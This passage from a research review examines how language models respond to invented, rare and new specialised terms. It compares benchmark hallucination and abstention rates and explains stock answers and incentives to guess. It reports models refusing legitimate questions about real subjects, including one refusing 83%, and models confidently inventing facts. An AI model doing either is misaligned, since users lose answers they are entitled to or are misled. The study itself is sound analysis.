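Specialised training had mixed effects. Google's MedGemma 4B hallucinated about medical pseudo-terms in 47% of replies, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. BioMistral 7B, another medical model, did worse than its general counterpart (76% against 67%), and so did the legal model SaulLM 7B on legal pseudo-terms (90% against 64%). A hospital that chooses a medical model because it can define more terms can't assume it will also be better at identifying unfamiliar ones.

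### What an abstention can hide

Jung and Gonen sort abstentions into five kinds. A model may express uncertainty, suggest that the user meant another term, ask for context, or break the term into parts and openly guess. In the fifth kind, which they call "presume", the model avoids the question but still treats the term as real, for instance by replying that "levamisole dermatitis" has no particular date of discovery. Such a reply lowers the hallucination rate, but it misleads anyone who wants to know whether the term is real.

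The scheme has no separate category for a flat "this does not exist". The nearest category, uncertainty, covers both "I don't know this term" and "I cannot confirm that it exists". The difference between not knowing a term and denying that it exists matters little for pseudo-terms, but when the term is real, the denial is false. Jung and Gonen's figures therefore show how often models decline to explain a real term, not how often they deny that it exists.

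An abstention can also contain false statements, as the reply about the "Delta Air train crash" did. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and found that 23 made specific claims about related concepts. After checking the claims on the web, they judged that 11 of the 64 replies (17.2%) contained false or invented information. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 28%. People who read the whole reply for help may believe the false information, though a program could avoid the problem by keeping only the sentence "I cannot find this term".

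### The same caution falls on real terms

To test whether models abstain selectively, Jung and Gonen asked eight models about made-up concepts and about real ones, both common (at least 500 occurrences in Dolma) and rare (no more than 15). Many models abstained much more on the made-up concepts than on the common ones, which is what a user wants. But the three best performers on the full benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on real concepts, so some of their success may come from a general tendency to abstain.

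Rare concepts are the more important comparison for anyone building an ontology. Where a model declines to explain made-up terms, it also tends to decline to explain rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, the abstention rate on made-up terms correlated at 0.777 with the rate on rare terms and at 0.306 with the rate on common ones.

The kinds of abstention match as well. To compare two groups of concepts, Jung and Gonen calculated

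TVD = ½ × Σ |pₖ − qₖ|,

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of abstentions of kind k in each group. A value of 0 means identical shares and 1 means no overlap. The median was 0.09 between made-up and rare concepts, compared with 0.43 between made-up and common ones. The labels behind this are less reliable than the simple judgement of whether a reply abstains, since both the judge and the human annotators agreed only moderately on the kind.

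Jung and Gonen conclude that pseudo-terms can stand in for rare terms in tests. But if, as this suggests, a model responds to obscure real terms much as it does to invented ones, then making it more likely to reject invented terms will probably also make it reject more real ones.

### Accepting inventions and refusing real questions

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, measures both errors, using different questions for each. The researchers mixed words from real names to create 8,000 animals, plants, bacteria and medicines that don't exist, such as the animal *Penapis lusitanica*, and checked the names against a species database and a list of medicines. The prompts state the category and are worded as if the thing exists, as in a request to know more about "animal Penapis lusitanica". The false acceptance rate is the share of replies that treat the thing as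 real.

To measure the opposite error, they generated 5,000 short factual questions from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed the models had seen in training. The false refusal rate is the share of these questions that a model declines to answer. This table gives both rates for eight of the 13 models.

| Model | Accepts an invented species or medicine | Refuses a question about a real subject |
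|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69% | 64% |

Models that accept fewer inventions tend to refuse more real questions. Bang and colleagues don't report a correlation between the two rates, but their figures for all 13 models give a rank correlation of about −0.59. Llama 3.1 8B is the most extreme case. Its low hallucination rate on *PhantomBench* looks less impressive given that it declined most of the Wikipedia questions and so answered only 9% of them correctly.

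The trade-off isn't inevitable, however. Claude 3 Haiku did badly on both measures, and Qwen 2.5 14B did better than Llama 3.3 70B on both. A model that distinguishes known terms from unknown ones more accurately can reduce one error without increasing the other, whereas greater caution alone reduces one and increases the other.

The table also suggests that differences between Llama versions may account for much of the apparent effect of size on *PhantomBench*, where the larger Llama model did worse. Jung and Gonen compared an 8-billion-parameter model from version 3.1 with a 70-billion-parameter model from version 3.3. When Bang and colleagues tested 70-billion-parameter models from those two versions, the models accepted 41% and 67% of the inventions, while the largest model from version 3.1 accepted the fewest of all.

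Acceptance rates were lower for a second set of invented names. Bang and colleagues had language models make up 1,950 businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and used a web search to confirm that they didn't exist. GPT-4o accepted 19% of these, compared with 66% of the species and medicines, though Mistral 7B still accepted 78%. Specialised names therefore seem harder for models, perhaps partly because a Latin species name looks authoritative and gives a model material for an answer. Asked about the made-up plant *Koponeniella brandegeei*, a Claude model replied that it was a flowering plant of the genus Koponeniella, native to Mexico, and added that it had no further facts. The genus comes from the name and "flowering plant" fits most plants, so only Mexico is a specific invention.

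Google's Gemma models refused every request about the invented medicines, but Bang and colleagues found that they refused requests about real medicines too. The refusal depended on the subject, not the name, so it was a fallback answer that happened to be correct for the invented medicines. A test containing only pseudo-terms could not have distinguished this fallback from recognition that a term was unfamiliar.

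### New words that look like mistakes

Recently coined words differ from pseudo-terms, which have no correct meaning, and from old rare terms, which may have appeared in training. They are real, but a model trained on earlier data may never have seen them. For *NewTerm*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2024) collected entries that the Cambridge, Collins and Oxford dictionaries added in 2022 and 2023. They selected 300 for each year, favouring those whose meaning is hard to deduce from the spelling. Examples are "Ziziphian", an inability to see the good in others, and "tall relative", an influential patron.

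The researchers asked multiple-choice or true-or-false questions about each term, once without its definition and once with it. For the 2022 terms, the definition raised the average accuracy of the main group of 15 models, which included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, from 58% to 87%. Unfamiliarity with the terms therefore explains most of the errors the models made without definitions.

Models almost never admitted that they did not know a term. Fewer than 2% of replies failed to answer, and most of those were refusals from models that did not know the term. The fixed options encouraged models to choose an answer. Deng and colleagues examined 135 wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and found three main causes: the model ignored the new term, avoided choosing it, or misread it, for example by taking "tall relative" to mean a relative of great height.

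In the true-or-false task, GPT-3.5 sometimes treated the new word as a spelling error and so judged the whole sentence wrong. Deng and colleagues don't say how often. The mistake amounts to a false denial, because the model treats a word that is new to it as an incorrect one. Jung and Gonen's judge would count the same reaction to "Clutterine" as a good abstention.

### "I have no record of this" and "this does not exist"

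The reply "I have no record of this" describes only the model, so it can be true of a pseudo-term, an obscure enzyme or a word coined last month. Failing to recognise a term supports the claim "This does not exist" only if the model would probably have recognised the term had it been real.

The point can be put as a calculation. Let r be the share of real terms in a list and k the probability that the model recognises a real term of that kind, and assume that it never "recognises" a pseudo-term. The probability that an unrecognised term is nevertheless real is

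P(real | not recognised) = r(1 − k) / [r(1 − k) + (1 − r)].

Suppose a curator submits terms from an established ontology, 99% of which are real, and the model recognises 90% of the real ones. The probability that an unrecognised term is real is then 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.01), or about 91%, so a model that denied all such terms would be wrong about nine times out of ten. If half of the list were made up, the probability would be 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%, and the same denials would mostly be right. These figures are illustrative, but they show that whether a denial is correct depends on where the list came from, and the model often lacks this information. *PhantomBench* is the extreme case because it contains no real terms, so every denial is right.

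The way the benchmark was built is another reason for caution. More than a quarter of the combinations that Jung and Gonen's program made up were already in Dolma. Even after that search, they call the remaining items "unattested" and treat that as a proxy for not existing. A model that answers from memory hasn't made any such search, so it has less reason than they did to say that a term does not exist.

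A flat "does not exist" reply can still be justified when a complete list provides the evidence. If the user supplies the current edition of a coding system and a code is missing from it, the code does not exist in that edition.

### Current frontier models

The newest model in Jung and Gonen's tests is Gemini 3.6 Flash, and neither *HalluLens* nor *NewTerm* covers anything later than 2024. The closest evidence on the leading models of late 2026 comes from tests of factual knowledge that count wrong answers and abstentions separately.

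The most detailed is a set of 6,000 questions that the testing company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe questions that only an expert would be expected to answer, on 42 topics from law to medicine. The models can't search the web, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With c, p, i and a as the numbers of each, the two main scores are

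Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The second formula leaves out the correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. For a pseudo-term, no answer can be correct or partially correct, so the formula reduces to i / (i + a), which is Jung and Gonen's rate.

The following table shows how the scores relate. Some of its entries follow from the published figures by these formulas and are approximate.

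| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which removed questions that had become too easy. This change lowers most scores, so it does not explain the very large improvement over the best index of 2025, 4.8. Wrong answers fell to about one question in eight.

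Most of Claude Fable 5.2's gain in reliability came from having the right answer more often. Its hallucination rate did not improve in the same way. When it fails to give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half of the time, even though the prompt invites it to abstain. This rate is more relevant to someone classifying rare terms, because the model is least likely to have the right answer for those.

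Google's latest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates in the Artificial Analysis ranking, both at 4%. Of every 100 questions they don't get right, they answer about four wrongly and abstain or give a partial answer on the rest. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reported that Carbon was the model "least likely to hallucinate". That description fits the metric, but a model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. In an earlier edition of the ranking, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy with 67%. A model that small can answer few of the questions correctly, so it must have declined almost all of them.

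Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their index has the corresponding weakness, since a model that abstained on every question would score 0, enough to rank fourth among the 36 models they first tested. They consider such a model unlikely because even the most cautious of the 36 attempted 42% of the questions.

Other reports on Anthropic's models show that greater knowledge does not always come with more restraint about answering when unsure. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy in the *AA-Omniscience* tests but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of a set of difficult questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%. It answered the other 27% wrongly, which is about two thirds of the questions it failed to get right. Anthropic reports that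 on factual questions without web access, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5, gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and has a slightly lower net score.

None of these tests counts false denials separately. *AA-Omniscience* counts a reply as not attempted if it admits ignorance or asks for context, and as incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer. It would probably count a statement that the subject of the question doesn't exist as incorrect, along with wrong dates and numbers. *HalluLens* doesn't count an attempt to correct a valid question about a real subject as a refusal, so the reply is checked for correctness and most likely fails. *PhantomBench* counts denials as abstentions. A model that often denies real terms could therefore look inaccurate on the first two benchmarks and careful on *PhantomBench*.

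## Why do answers converge as terms become less familiar?

Many neural networks, not only language models, give increasingly similar outputs as their inputs become less like the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that these outputs often approach a constant, which is the best guess possible without using the input. Language models seem to do something similar, and how people train, score and run them can increase the repetition.

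### The best constant guess

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Kang and colleagues define the optimal constant solution as

f* = argmin_f (1/N) × Σ L(f, yᵢ),

which means the single output f with the lowest average loss L over the N correct answers yᵢ in the training data. The inputs don't appear in the formula.

For a network that sorts inputs into categories, the loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct category. If the network gives every input the same probabilities, its average loss is lowest when those probabilities match each category's share of the training data. For example, if 70% of the training terms are diseases and 30% are drugs, a network that ignores the term and always gives "disease" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61. An even split gives 0.69, and 99% for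 "disease" gives 1.39, because the loss on each drug is then large.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data, such as sketches instead of photographs. To measure the difference, they trained a small separate classifier to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. This classifier scores 0.5 if it can only guess and 1 if it is always right. The higher its score, the closer the main network's outputs came to the best constant guess. The pattern held for three loss functions and two types of network, including transformers, the type used in today's language models.

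Nearly all the data were images. The one text dataset was a set of Amazon reviews, which the researchers gave to DistilBERT, a small language model. Of the reviews by new users, they kept only those the model misclassified. Models are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may itself have moved the outputs closer to the constant.

Each layer of a neural network computes σ(Wφ(x) + b), where φ(x) is a list of numbers describing the input, W is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned constants, the biases, and σ is a simple function. Only φ(x) depends on the input. The more Kang and colleagues rotated images of digits or added noise to small photographs, the smaller Wφ(x) became in the later layers. The weights respond mainly to a few patterns that are common in the training data, and the altered images matched those patterns less well. When Wφ(x) is close to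 zero, the biases determine the output. The researchers calculated the output from the biases alone and found that it was close to the best single guess for all inputs.

A hypothetical classifier with two categories, "drug" and "disease", shows the effect. Let s be the signal from the term, which is negative if it points to "drug", and let b = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 be the bias towards "disease". The probability of "disease" is 1/(1 + e^−(s + b)).

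| Term | Signal s | Probability of "disease" |
|---|---|---|
| A well-known drug | −4 | 4% |
| An obscure drug | −0.4 | 61% |
| A drug the network knows nothing about | 0 | 70% |

The network has some correct information about the obscure drug, but too little to overcome the bias. A model can therefore give a stock answer even when it has partial knowledge of a term.

### When networks don't revert

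Outputs revert to the constant only when an unfamiliar input produces a weak signal, and some unfamiliar inputs produce a strong one. Kang and colleagues found that adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a network, moved the outputs further from the constant. They also tested a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Its estimates moved towards the constant when the researchers blurred the faces. When they added isolated wrong pixels, the network instead predicted higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles.

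*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on networks whose σ is the common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions and computes a straight-line function in each. The outermost regions extend indefinitely, and so do their lines, so the network can become extremely confident far from its training data. This is compatible with reversion, because an unusual input, such as a blurred photograph, need not contain extremely large numbers.

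Even when the signal is weak, the biases may not match the best constant guess. Kang and colleagues mathematically analysed a simplified network with two categories and showed that its final bias depends on the training examples nearest the boundary between them. The bias approximates the best constant guess only if each category's share of those examples is similar to its share of the whole training set.

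For specialised terms, a name with a familiar part, such as "levamisole dermatitis", is probably the equivalent of the wrinkle problem. We should therefore expect stock answers mainly for names whose parts reveal little. This would fit GPT-4's errors on the Gene Ontology, where its wrong answers often belonged to concepts with names similar to the right one.

### The blind guess in language models

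A language model has already learned a great deal in pretraining when fine-tuning begins. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that its fallback answers come mainly from the fine-tuning examples it lacked the knowledge to answer. When an example is familiar, the model can reduce its loss by building on a connection between question and answer that it has already learned. When an example is unfamiliar, it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers such examples tend to have. The result is the blind guess,

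P_unf(y) = argmin_P(y) Σ L(P(y), sᵢ),

where the sum covers only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i, and P(y) is a probability distribution over answers that is the same for every question.

The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with options A to D. To estimate familiarity, they showed the original model a few sample questions and then measured the probability p it gave to the correct letter. They counted a question as unfamiliar if p was below about 70% (−ln p above 0.36). The unfamiliar group therefore includes questions that the model could partly answer, as well as questions that are difficult rather than obscure.

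They fine-tuned two models on multiple-choice questions, varying how often each letter was correct. In the first model's training data, all four letters were correct equally often. The second model's data was the same for familiar questions, but the answer to unfamiliar questions was B half of the time and C half of the time. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter and the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

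The second model's answers moved towards the shares of each answer among the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples alone. Half of the examples were familiar, so the shares across all of the data were 12.5% each for A and D and 37.5% each for B and C. The blind guess is therefore different from the best constant guess over all of the data.

The second test used TriviaQA, a collection of short factual questions. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each question from the original model and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then fine-tuned three models:

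| Answers in the fine-tuning data | Replies as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, true answers for the rest | More "I don't know" replies |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed without regard to familiarity | No change with familiarity |

The third model, the control, was trained on "I don't know" answers as often as the second model but did not learn to use them selectively, so the effect depends on which training examples have that answer.

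The results don't show that models repeat the same wrong answer in every task. TriviaQA has thousands of possible answers, and a question usually indicates whether the answer is a person or a place. Kang and colleagues didn't count how often particular wrong answers recurred. Longer replies may keep the same form while their content varies. Asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, a puppet series, a model they had fine-tuned on plot summaries described a yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. As titles became less familiar, the model's summaries remained about as detailed but contained more errors.

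Term typing is closer to MMLU because it has a limited set of answers. However, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned each model for one task, whereas a general assistant learns from many kinds of examples at once. They say their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones. Many rare terms are probably partly familiar.

### How a mixed guess becomes a single answer

A blind guess can be a mixture of labels and still produce the same reply every time. For example, if 70% of the unfamiliar terms in the fine-tuning data were labelled "disease" and 30% were labelled "drug", the blind guess would have the same 70/30 split. The next table shows how a model would reply to 1,000 unknown terms, 700 of them diseases and 300 drugs, if the names gave it no information.

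| Decoding | "Disease" | "Drug" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1,000 | 0 | 700 |
| Random sampling, temperature 0.5 | about 845 | about 155 | about 638 |
| Random sampling, temperature 1 | about 700 | about 300 | about 580 |

Greedy decoding produces "disease" for every unknown term, which is also the most accurate strategy as long as the test terms have the same mix of categories as the training data. Random sampling makes the answers more varied, but they remain unrelated to the terms.

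Greedy decoding picks the most probable option, however small its lead. Even with 125 types to choose from, a model would give 1,000 identical replies if "disease" had a probability of 5% each time and every other type had less.

### Rewards for guessing and declining

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is whatever earns the highest average reward on the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues gave Llama 2 a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. With four options that are equally likely to be correct, a blind guess earns on average

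¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75.

Guessing is better than abstaining if abstaining loses 3 points, as a wrong answer does, but abstaining is better if it loses none. The researchers trained models under each rule on MMLU and TriviaQA. As the questions became less familiar, the models that lost points for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, while the others increasingly abstained.

A model that is correct with probability p gets an average reward of 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 by answering. If the reward for abstaining is 0, answering is better only when p is above 60%. If it is −3, answering is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. Before this training, the researchers had already taught the models to abstain on 40% or 50% of questions. Reinforcement learning works on replies that a model already produces, so the same rewards might have less effect on a model that never abstains.

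When categories are unequal in size, a stock answer can score higher than abstaining. In the example with 70% diseases and 30% drugs, a model that always replies "disease" scores 5 × 0.7 − 3 = 0.5 points on average without knowing anything about the individual terms. Abstaining scores 0. Guessing "disease" 70% of the time and "drug" 30% of the time is correct for 58% of terms and scores −0.1. These rewards therefore favour answering "disease" every time, whereas fine-tuning on target answers favours the mixed guess.

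Kang and colleagues found a similar effect in the 2023 study of image networks. They trained a network to predict the reward for each action, with +1 for choosing the correct one of ten classes, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A random guess at the class scores −3.5 on average. As the researchers added noise, the network's predictions approached −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so a program that chose the action with the highest predicted reward abstained more often. An ordinary classifier never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data. Reversion can therefore produce either a stock category or a stock refusal, depending on the training.

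The model that assigns rewards can have fallback answers too. Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that such a model tended to rate any unfamiliar answer as correct if the unfamiliar examples in its training were all correct, and as false if they were all false. A reward model of the first kind could rate an invented category for an unfamiliar term as correct, and further training would then reinforce the invention.

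### Tests that give no credit for declining

Public tests may create the same pressure to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who guess on an exam. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can never lower the score. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will outscore the one that admits uncertainty.

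The argument depends on such tests being common and on developers paying attention to them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reviewed popular benchmarks in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) and found that most score answers this way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam among them. Developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and models for release, so the scoring can affect a model even if nobody trains it on the tests. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also reports that human raters often prefer confident answers, which reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards.

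Kalai and colleagues demonstrated the incentive with a simple method for reducing errors, which they tested on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. A model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows accuracy and a net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with method | Net score, normal | Net score, with method |
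|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For all four models, a developer would reject the method if they looked only at accuracy but adopt it if they looked at the net score. This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the models' guessing comes from it. The reward experiment on Llama 2 is better evidence of cause and effect, although it used a small model and rewards that the researchers chose.

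The models also kept guessing when told not to guess unless they were confident. Kalai and colleagues stated in the question that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer. All four models still gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored better by abstaining every time. They may have misjudged how likely they were to be right, or they may have learned to answer regardless of the instructions. But Google's more recent Gemini 4 models rarely give a wrong answer when they don't know the right one.

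An incentive to guess doesn't by itself make the guesses alike. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT gave the name of a statistical quantity, Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek a "Perfect Guard Group Buy", all of them wrong. In an earlier test, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. For guesses to be identical, something else must favour one answer. A short list of categories can do that, because a model that can't tell the terms apart does best by always choosing the most common category.

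Kalai and colleagues also argue that pretraining produces errors before any test creates an incentive to guess. In their simplified setting, a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The result assumes that the facts follow no pattern. This is nearly true of Gene Ontology numbers, since a concept's name reveals little about its number, but not of categories, because many names contain clues to the category. The full formula also subtracts 2/|E|, where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. With 364 wrong birthdays, this term is about 0.005. With four categories, and so three wrong answers, it is 0.67, which usually leaves no useful lower limit. The theory is therefore more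 relevant to invented identifiers than to stock categories.

### Shared favourites

Models also converge on questions they can easily answer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one example from each of 96 everyday categories, with prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model received each prompt up to eight times at a requested temperature of 1. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named, and "hammer" 95% of the tools. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the replies, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58%. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of the replies were "serendipity".

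Word frequency alone does not explain which answers models favour. Parikh compared the answers with word frequencies in several text collections and found that the top answer was the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories. If models had picked among the answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have made up 12% of replies on average, instead of 63%.

People also favour certain answers, but less strongly. In 20 categories that a survey of American students also covered, the top answer made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the students' first answers. The comparison is imperfect because the students listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave one word.

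Even when models did not give the favourite answer, ketchup, 91% of the condiments they named were mustard. Parikh had earlier asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", and 44% of the replies were "durian". Similarly, asking a model for a less obvious category may produce another stock answer instead of a more informative one.

Parikh tested versions of open models that developers had released from several stages of training, to find out when the favourite answers emerge. The table below shows the share of replies that matched the most common answer among the 105 models.

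| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on example answers | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

In all three, the largest change came with fine-tuning on example answers. For the largest model, the variety of answers within a category fell from the equivalent of about nine equally likely answers to two and a half, and then to about two.

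Part of this change occurs because the fine-tuned models have learned to answer the question, whereas a pretrained model may continue the text in some other way. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities the models gave to a few popular answers in each category. The pretrained models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning left the ranking about the same but raised the favourite's share of the probability from 44% to 58%. Pretraining seems to determine most of the favourites, and fine-tuning makes some models choose them more often.

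Researchers disagree about which later stage reduces diversity most. Parikh reports that two 2026 studies of some of the same open models, one by Fortier and colleagues and one by Samanta and colleagues, also found that answers had converged by the end of fine-tuning on examples. Liu (2026) attributes the loss to preference tuning, and GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) show that common forms of reinforcement learning optimise towards a distribution with a single peak. These studies used different tasks and measures, so more than one stage may contribute. The evidence for convergence between models is also uneven. Parikh reports that Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier study that compared the meanings of answers automatically, and found that it had counted 20% to 32% of pairs of truly different answers as similar. The census avoids this problem by counting exact matches.

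Parikh also measured how unusual each model's answers are. The surprisal of an answer a is

s(a) = −log₂[(n(a) + 1) / (N + V)],

where n(a) is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the number of all their answers in the category, and V is the number of different answers. An increase of one bit means that the answer is about half as common among the other models.

DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 had the same pretraining but averaged 1.61 and 3.23 bits on this measure, so later training does not always make answers more conventional. Reasoning usually made them more conventional. In 25 models that can run with or without reasoning, the average was 1.54 bits with each model's default reasoning setting and 2.10 with reasoning off.

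Temperature had a large effect on some models. WizardLM-2 was one of the most unusual models at temperature 1 but the most conventional at temperature 0. However, 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5, showed no change in variety when Parikh requested temperature 0. Commercial services may therefore not use greedy decoding even when a user requests it.

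The census alone can't explain why unfamiliar terms produce more repetition, because many trees are familiar to the models. But it suggests that when a term provides no information, "What kind of thing is levamisole?" may become similar to "Name a kind of thing", and a model that strongly favours one answer would then give it for term after term.

### Which explanations apply to specialised terms?

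The experiments on why answers converge used images, general questions and everyday words, as the table shows, so applying their findings to ontology terms is an inference.

| Proposed cause | Where researchers tested it | Evidence from specialised terms |
|---|---|---|
| Reversion to a constant guess | Mostly images, one set of reviews | Indirect: repeated identifiers and near-constant answers to gibberish |
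| Blind guess learned from unfamiliar examples | MMLU and TriviaQA, with Llama 2 7B | Not tested in these studies |
| Scoring that rewards guessing | SimpleQA and a review of benchmarks | Not tested in these studies, apart from the single question about PGGB |
| Loss of diversity after pretraining | Everyday categories | Not tested in these studies |

Two earlier results provide indirect evidence for reversion. Three of four models tended to repeat the identifiers of well-known Gene Ontology concepts, and GPT-3.5 seems to have given nearly constant answers about gibberish football terms. Neither experiment measured the models' internal signals, so the results support the prediction but do not confirm the mechanism.

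Pythia gave just 30 identifiers for thousands of anatomical terms without ever going through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so extreme repetition doesn't require any training after pretraining. Blind guessing learned after pretraining, human raters and later losses of diversity can't explain Pythia's answers, although they may still affect the assistants people use today. Greedy decoding could have produced much of the repetition from a broad but slightly uneven distribution.

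Code 84120, the urine test that nearly all of the models in the medical billing study repeated most often, is harder to explain. The blind-guess account would require models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to have learned similar answers from their unfamiliar examples. It seems more likely that the models picked up a shared favourite in pretraining, since the three companies' training data probably overlap. But none of these studies traced the code to its source, which can be hard to do. For example, "serendipity" was the most common answer to "Pick a word", yet the pretrained OLMo 3.1 32B never gave it in 199 attempts. After fine-tuning, it was the model's top answer, at 14%, although it appeared in only 395 of about 2.15 million fine-tuning examples.

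## What inside the network decides between answering and declining?

Fine-tuning taught Llama 2 to reply "I don't know" mainly to unfamiliar questions, so something inside the network must differ between familiar and unfamiliar ones. Researchers have since found parts of several language models that respond to whether a name is familiar. They disagree about how much these parts affect the reply. Most of their tests used people, places, films and songs instead of specialised terms.

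### Features and how to test them

While a language model processes text, it holds a list of numbers for each token, the hidden state, and every layer updates it. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024, the list has 2,304 numbers. Individual numbers are often hard to interpret, so researchers train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each hidden state from a few patterns in a large collection:

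x ≈ b + Σ aⱼdⱼ

Here x is the hidden state, b is a constant, dⱼ is pattern number j, called a feature, and aⱼ is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the number of features in use, so nearly all the aⱼ are zero for any one token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so a label such as "unknown name" is a human interpretation.

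A feature could be active on every unfamiliar name without affecting the reply. To test for an effect, researchers steer the model by adding αdⱼ to the hidden state, where α sets the strength, and check whether the reply changes. They can also suppress a feature by altering the network's weights so that no layer can write dⱼ into the hidden state.

### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They asked Gemma 2 2B and the larger Gemma 2 9B to complete facts such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the names in between.

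For each feature, they calculated the share of unknown names that activated it minus the share of known names that did. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. They wanted a feature that worked for all four types of name, so they chose the one whose lowest score across the types was highest. They found a known-name feature the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best features were in the middle layers.

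The unknown-name feature was active on "Wilson Brown", a player who does not exist, and also on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Every word in "20 Angry Men" is common, so the feature doesn't just respond to rare words.

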